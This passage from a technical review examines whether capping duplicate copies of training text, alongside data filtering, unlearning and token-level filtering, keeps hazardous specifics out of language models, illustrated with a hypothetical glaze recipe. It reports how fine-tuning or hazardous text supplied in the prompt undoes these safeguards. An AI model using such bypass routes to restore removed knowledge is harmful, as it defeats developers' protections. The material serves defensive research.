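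When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests outside biology, such as general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension, and describe the filter's effects on general tests as minor. They tested high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge worth keeping.

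The removed knowledge was also hard to put back. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text close to the hazardous subject. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. A developer could also test copy control by fine-tuning on harmless text. If the model then starts giving the Marlow Brown recipe, it had already stored the recipe.

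### What the unfiltered model learned from deduplicated text

For controlling duplication, the more important result is from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained. It reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio even though its web text had already been deduplicated, so removing repeats evidently does not stop a model from picking up this kind of knowledge.

The score is less impressive than it looks, though. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, and guessing alone scores g, then a total score of s means that it knows a fraction

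k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

of the answers. With random guessing, a score of 50% means the model knows a third of them. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. A model that guessed this way would need to know only about 7% of the answers to reach 50%. The researchers therefore also used two sets of questions that are harder to game. One left out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The unfiltered model beat the filtered ones on both, so at least part of its score reflects real knowledge.

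Some of that knowledge may also come from the last 50 billion training tokens, where the researchers gave subject-specific text more weight. They also didn't train a model on the same web text without deduplication, so the experiment can't show whether removing copies lowered the score.

The result is still evidence against relying on deduplication to keep facts out of a model. A fact can pass the threshold frequency if enough pages state it in different words, even if no page has a copy. But the result doesn't show whether the model can recite those pages. Nobody ran an extraction test on it, and a model can pick the right option out of four without being able to recite any page. The questions also mostly test general knowledge, which copy control is supposed to leave in place, rather than hazardous specifics. The pottery equivalent would be asking which ingredient turns a glaze brown, not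 how many grams of it to use.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, came closer to measuring specifics. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model WMDP-Bio questions without the answer options and had three language models judge the replies. A reply counted as actionable if at least one judge found procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details of particular biological agents in it. The original model gave such details in 45.0% of its replies. After unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove knowledge, only 8.4% of the replies were correct, but 13.8% still contained actionable details. That share was 38.7% on the 142 questions whose correct answer was itself actionable. These figures include wrong answers, so some of the details may have been useless, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed them.

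Lee, Han and Yun's own method keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains the model to refuse. The method reduced actionable replies to 6.9%, but the model also refused 30.1% of harmless virology questions. It also assumes that nobody outside the company has the model's parameters.

### Weapons, medicine and viruses

Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

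(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Two thirds of the above-chance score therefore remained. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment is a weak test of how filtering could affect a more capable one.

Filtering doesn't always work, either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 result that one filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as producing toxic text doesn't require precise knowledge.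 Hazardous specifics are precise, so filtering may work on them, but they are also much narrower than the fields researchers have tested.

Deleting whole documents removes a lot of harmless text along with the hazardous part. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

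Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for deleting documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not noticeably lower scores in other subjects. In free-form responses to medical questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers less often, by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

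Of the subject-based methods, token filtering comes closest to the aim of copy control. In principle, it could remove Marlow Brown's eight numbers and keep the explanation of why iron turns the glaze brown. Goldfish loss, by contrast, skips tokens regardless of their content. Unlike copy control, however, token filtering needs a classifier that can recognize hazardous numbers.

Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. Copy control probably works less well on larger models, because they need fewer exposures to memorize the copies that remain. A thorough subject filter leaves them much less to learn from. Rathi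 and Radford caution that the trend for filters could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few samples that slip through.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins rather than from text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well each model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein correlated with the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on other proteins. Most of the drop came from one virus family, the retroviruses. The researchers trained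 each model only once.

Their data had already been thinned much more strictly than in ordinary deduplication. It contained one representative from each cluster of similar proteins, with clusters drawn at about 50% identity. The unfiltered models still learned enough about viruses for filtering to make a difference. This fits the *Deep Ignorance* result that thinning out similar examples does not stop a model from learning what the remaining ones have in common.

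When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, which is more encouraging for controlling specifics. The models evidently needed data from a family to do well on it and could not readily make up for its absence with data from the others. If recipes behave the same way, a model trained without the Marlow Brown recipe would not recover its ingredient weights from other glazes, though it might still devise a brown glaze of its own.

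Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than 80 dollars in computing time, even at 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would also cost less than 100 dollars, despite taking 10,000 steps. Suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, whereas most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

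### Documents that the filter misses

Every filter misses some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left varying shares of the Spanish stories in the data. Filtering worked well when it removed all of them, but it quickly became less effective once even a few remained.

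Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. The first few errors did the most damage. A developer can compensate for these errors by making the filter more aggressive, but this also deletes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse overall.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that developers may not notice a bad filter. They tested their classifiers on documents written by language models, and one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. But when they used it to check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

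Shilov, Cloud and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which tolerates classifier misses better. Before training, they reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer). Documents that the classifier recognizes can change only the reserved part. After training, they set that part to zero. Missed documents could change any part of the model, but they mostly changed the reserved part, because the model had already begun to handle Spanish there.

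To measure what still got through, the researchers worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to reach the same level:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (Spanish tokens the classifier missed)

When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was missed, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. This is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a second experiment, a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia lost more of its biology knowledge than it would have with either of two filters. The method required the equivalent of about 5% more computation. Both experiments used tiny models and harmless subjects.

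In a related approach, Roland and colleagues add a small module to the model for each dual-use subject and remove it when a user shouldn't have access. In their tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, this method removed knowledge far better than filtering did when only part of the data had labels.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the 20% of training text that looked most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting that text. With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical text. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20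 times as many, and general performance barely changed. An attacker would still need little fine-tuning, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model originally trained on.

Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, so their experiments don't show how well suppression works when the classifier misses documents. A missed document stays in the ordinary training data instead of entering the suppression set, so suppression can counteract it only by making the model worse at the whole subject. In medicine, the models did get worse at texts and exams outside the suppressed documents. This seems less promising for a single recipe, because making a model worse at predicting other glazes wouldn't specifically target the number 1,263.

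### Whether fewer copies would help

None of these studies varied the number of copies and the quality of the filter together, so we can only infer whether limiting copies could reduce the damage from documents the filter misses.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, although fewer than half of the documents it flags are actually hazardous. Suppose a filter for pottery recipes is equally good and judges each page independently, because every site surrounds the recipe with different text. The chance that at least one of n pages gets through is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

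| Pages with the recipe | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 exact copies and 30 variants | 1.4 | 76% |
| 40 exact copies | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 exact copy and 30 variants | 0.6 | 47% |
| 1 exact copy | 0.02 | 2% |

Deduplicating before filtering would therefore help a great deal if the recipe circulated only as exact copies, but much less if many variants remained. The order also matters, because filtering the 40 copies before deduplicating them would leave a 55% chance that at least one copy would survive.

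If whole pages are identical, the filter will classify them all the same way, so it will miss either all 40 or none. Deduplication doesn't change the 2% chance of a miss, but it reduces the number of copies that get through when the filter does miss from 40 to one. The planting experiments suggest that this would greatly reduce recitation.

A developer could even use copies to improve filtering. Before removing duplicates, they could group the copies of each page and delete the entire group if the filter flags any of them. If the filter's verdicts were independent, the chance of missing a recipe would fall from 2% for a single page to 0.04% for two copies. False alarms would also become more common, because a harmless page with many copies would have many chances to be flagged.

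This reasoning applies to repeated pages, but the documents that the filter missed in the Spanish experiment were different stories that each helped the model learn Spanish, so removing duplicates would hardly have reduced their number. The same is probably true of broad subjects such as virology, where the missed documents are mostly separate papers and articles. Limiting copies could therefore plausibly keep a model from memorizing a particular set of numbers that a filter misses, but not from learning a whole field.

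Filtering can also increase how often a model sees the documents the filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of training tokens constant, so their filtered models made slightly more than one pass over the smaller dataset. If the deleted documents were of average length, that would be about 1.09 passes, which adds little risk. A developer who filtered out half the data and made two passes over the rest would double the model's exposures to every page the filter missed.

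### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model can use a procedure supplied in its prompt even if it never learned that procedure in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect their method to be similarly vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, and copy control has the same weakness.

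O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same tool directly. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, by giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

The reply is convincing when the hazardous part is a fact that anyone can look up and use, such as a temperature. It is weaker when a person can find the page but can't carry out the procedure. A capable model can explain unfamiliar terms, convert quantities and diagnose a failed attempt better than a search engine can. A potter who pastes the Marlow Brown page into a prompt and asks why the glaze came out green would get much the same help whether the model had trained on 40 copies of the recipe or none.

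## Effects on general competence

Deleting 39 of the 40 copies of Marlow Brown would not noticeably affect a model's general competence, because the page is such a small part of the training data. But copy control applies to all text, so the developer also has to limit copies of encyclopedia articles, medical advice and program code. In the C4 experiment, Lee and colleagues found that models trained without the repeats predicted text about as well as the model trained with them. In other experiments, removing some kinds of repetition improved a model, while removing others made it worse.

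### How heavy repetition damages a model

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that occurred once, and the other 10% from a small sample repeated many times. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the sample equaled 0.1% of the data and was repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text almost as badly as a 340-million-parameter model.

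Repeating a larger sample a few times or a tiny sample thousands of times did little harm. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks when a model can only just memorize the repeated text and must use much of its capacity to do so.

Repetition in the training data did the most harm to models' ability to copy text from their prompts, a skill that doesn't depend on memorized text. The researchers measured how well models predicted a paragraph that appeared 11 times in the prompt, which mainly tests copying. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful number of repetitions, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. The same amount of repetition hurt performance on ordinary text by no more than a 15% cut in model size would.

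Removing heavy repetition can therefore improve general competence as well as reduce recitation. The gain in competence comes from removing text that is repeated on a huge scale, such as advertisements and page templates. The repeated text in the main example came to 10 billion tokens, whereas 40 copies of a 400-token recipe come to 16,000.

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that models with hundreds of billions of parameters might be harmed by text repeated only twice if they trained on 100 billion tokens. Developers now train on far more text and often repeat the best of it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that models keep learning from repeated text, but that the harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repetitions. This harm is greater for larger models and for smaller amounts of distinct text.

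### When removing more copies stops helping

Some early results favoured removing as many duplicates as possible. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that less aggressive MinHash settings removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that removing more duplicates did not always help. They built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, a public archive. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of two versions, one deduplicated within each snapshot and the other across all snapshots.

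Deduplicating across all snapshots reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with no deduplication. Deduplicating within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced a clearly better model.

One snapshot from 2013 suggests why. The researchers deduplicated backwards from the newest snapshot, which removed about 90% of the 2013 text because it also appeared in later snapshots. They then trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

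Good pages probably stay online longer than bad ones. If a pottery course appears in all 96 snapshots and a spam page in only one, a model trains on the course 96 times as often as on the spam. After deduplication across snapshots, it trains on each equally often, so spam makes up a larger share of the data.

Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deduplicating pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. Marlow Brown, with 40 copies, is in the second group.

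However, the copies themselves may not be what helps. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, selected 138 billion tokens in several ways from a filtered web dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens that contained many duplicates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%:

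| Selection | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicated documents, chosen at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Documents chosen at random without deduplication | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least 7 duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of each document that ranked high on both quality score and number of duplicates | 46.1 | 46.0 |

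The selection with the most duplicates did worst. Random selection worked better before deduplication than after it because widely copied documents were more likely to be picked, and the sample was small enough to contain few duplicates. A high number of copies was evidently a sign of quality. The best selection used the number of copies to choose documents but kept only one copy of each.

This result favors copy control because a developer can count the copies, use the count to choose documents, and then discard the extras. But the method worked with a dataset about 27 times larger than the selection. When Fang and colleagues selected the same amount from a pool only twice that size, repeating the better documents gave the best results.

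### A cap that depends on frequency and length

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a frequency cap that varies from passage to passage. The method splits documents into lines or sentences, merges very short ones, and counts how often each passage occurs in the whole dataset. It then uses the count and the passage's length to decide how many copies to keep.

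The rule imitates a common shortcut in deduplication. Imagine dealing C copies of a passage at random into N piles and keeping only those that are alone in their pile. The expected number kept is

g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

Longer passages are more likely to be templates or wholesale copies, so a second factor reduces the number for them:

α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/L₀)

Here L is the passage's length in characters, and L₀ is the length from which only one copy stays. The number of copies to keep, rounded up, is

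T(C, L) = ⌈1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L)⌉

Wang and colleagues set N to 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97, and L₀ to 512. Suppose that Marlow Brown's firing instructions are a single line of 64 characters with 40 copies. Then g is 40 × 0.97³⁹, or about 12.2, and α is 0.875. The rule keeps ⌈1 + 11.2 × 0.875⌉ = 11 copies. Other cases work out as follows:

| Copies in the data | Kept at 64 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 characters or more |
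|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept is highest for passages that have about 33 copies, and falls for passages that have more. To avoid leaving documents full of gaps, the method deletes surplus text only in unbroken stretches of at least 100 characters, so more copies may survive than the table shows.

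The rule is better at preserving general competence than at limiting memorization of hazardous specifics. A recipe's weights and temperatures tend to appear in short lines, which keep the most copies, and the rule is most lenient at close to 40 copies. The Hubble experiments tested 4 and 16 copies, on either side of 11, and at 16 the larger model could already supply most facts from a biography.

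Like MinHash, the method can delete numbers that occur only once, because it replaces all numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder before comparing passages.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained models with about 30 billion parameters on 295 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu, an educational part of FineWeb. The table gives the average of eight tests and the scores on the two that measure recall of facts. The last three rows combine removal of near-duplicate documents with a further step:

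| Processing of the data | Average | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.89 | 25.87 | 78.75 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 51.51 | 27.65 | 77.92 |
| One copy kept of each repeated passage | 52.14 | 24.32 | 77.36 |
| Repeated strings removed with suffix arrays | 52.79 | 28.67 | 78.06 |
| Frequency and length rule | 52.90 | 28.14 | 78.89 |

The variable rule's advantage over suffix arrays is too small to mean much. The comparison with keeping one copy is more informative because both methods find repeated passages in the same way. The variable rule scored 0.76 points higher on average, and nearly 90% of that difference came from the two tests of factual recall. Keeping one copy scored higher on MMLU and on one of the two mathematics tests. A strict cap may therefore reduce a model's knowledge of specific facts more than its general skills.

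The kind of text at each frequency helps explain the loss. After removing near-duplicate documents, Wang and colleagues found that lines with more than 20 copies made up 11% of the text. These were mostly page templates, menus, copyright notices, advertisements and automatic messages. Lines with two to four copies made up 22%, and the less frequent duplicates included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposts and passages shared between versions of a document. A cap of 20 copies would thus remove mostly boilerplate and reduce competence little, but the planting experiments suggest that 20 copies is too many to prevent memorization. A cap of one would also remove copies of ordinary prose.

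### Repeating good text on purpose

Like Reflection AI, many developers remove copies and then put some repetition back. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical procedure for an open family of models. Its developers reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-duplicates and repeated strings. They then scored the rest for quality, discarded the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained on 500 billion tokens from the same collection and kept this repetition, with documents occurring 2 to 7 times. Developers can also repeat a whole dataset of good text. The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) were trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens.

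Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset produced better models than one pass over a dataset ten times larger that included it, when they strengthened a training setting that discourages overfitting. Distinct text of equal quality was better still. With the total number of training tokens fixed, a model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 after one pass over distinct text and 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much text.

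Some developers use the original number of copies to decide how often to repeat a document. *K2-V2* (2025) repeats documents with 2 to 5 copies three times, those with up to 100 copies five times, and those with more than 1,000 copies ten times. Marlow Brown would go from 40 copies to five, the same as under a cap of five, while a page with two copies would rise to three. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that, in most languages checked, documents with no duplicates and those with the most tend to be of lower quality. It therefore repeats documents with a moderate number of copies the most, up to ten times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) provides optional weights that rise with the number of copies but stop rising for very large groups, which are often spam.

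Repetition of this kind can undo a cap. If a developer keeps five copies of Marlow Brown and then repeats each one seven times, the model gets 35 exposures, almost as many as the original 40, and even a single copy would give it seven.

Hazardous technical text could plausibly score as high quality. The quality classifier for Olmo 3 learned from examples that included chatbot conversations and forum answers explaining things in simple terms, and a clear step-by-step procedure resembles both. Olmo 3's developers also gave extra weight to science, technology and software. *CuraWeb* (2026) favours pages about education, health and programming over shopping and property. A developer can keep hazardous text from being repeated too often by applying the cap last, after deciding what to repeat, and by counting every pass over the data as another copy.

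### The cost in rare facts

The number of documents that mention a fact strongly affects whether a model learns it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

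The researchers also tested for causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. A cap of five would cut 40 copies to an eighth, which at that rate would lower accuracy by about 9 points. The loss would usually be smaller, probably, because most documents about a well-known fact are not copies of one another and a cap would not remove them. The document counts are also rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample that the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question.

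The loss would be greatest for harmless facts that circulate mainly as copies, such as the settings for an old machine. Feldman's argument about rare examples implies the same kind of loss. Kandpal and colleagues found that letting a model look up documents made it depend less on what it had learned in training, so a search tool could make up for part of the loss.

### Capping all text or only flagged passages

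A cap on all text needs only a program that finds copies. A developer could avoid losing harmless facts by capping only the passages that a classifier flags as possibly hazardous, but any dangerous page the classifier misses keeps all its copies.

Such a classifier can be very imprecise. Minder and colleagues used one that scores documents from 0 to 5 for many kinds of harm, and it gave 4.7% of the distinct documents a score of 3 or higher. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, check 975 documents that had scored 5. It rated 2.7% of them severely harmful and 61% benign. The false alarms included source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals. Minder and colleagues did not measure how many harmful documents scored below 3.

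False alarms do less damage under a cap on copies than under a filter. Deleting 1,000 documents with the top score would remove about 27 severely harmful ones and 610 benign ones. Capping them at one copy each would keep all the benign documents, but also the harmful ones. Deleting a page is safer if a developer is confident that it is dangerous, but a targeted cap makes more sense for the many pages that a classifier flags and nobody has time to check.

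Limiting copies within a technical subject can improve a model's knowledge of it. *Primus* (2025) reports that deduplication reduced 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from FineWeb to 0.23 billion. Llama 3.1 8B did significantly better on cybersecurity questions after further training on the deduplicated text than after training on an equally large sample with the duplicates left in, presumably because the deduplicated text covered more distinct material. This suggests that a targeted cap would do little harm to legitimate expertise, but could also make a model more capable in a dual-use field while making it less likely to recite any one page.

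A developer could also combine the two approaches by deduplicating all text and then deliberately repeating only unflagged pages. Under Olmo 3's scheme, a flagged page would occur once instead of up to seven times. If the classifier flagged 4.7% of documents, the developer could still repeat the best of the other 95%. A dangerous page that the classifier missed would occur at most seven times, not counting near-duplicates and paraphrases.
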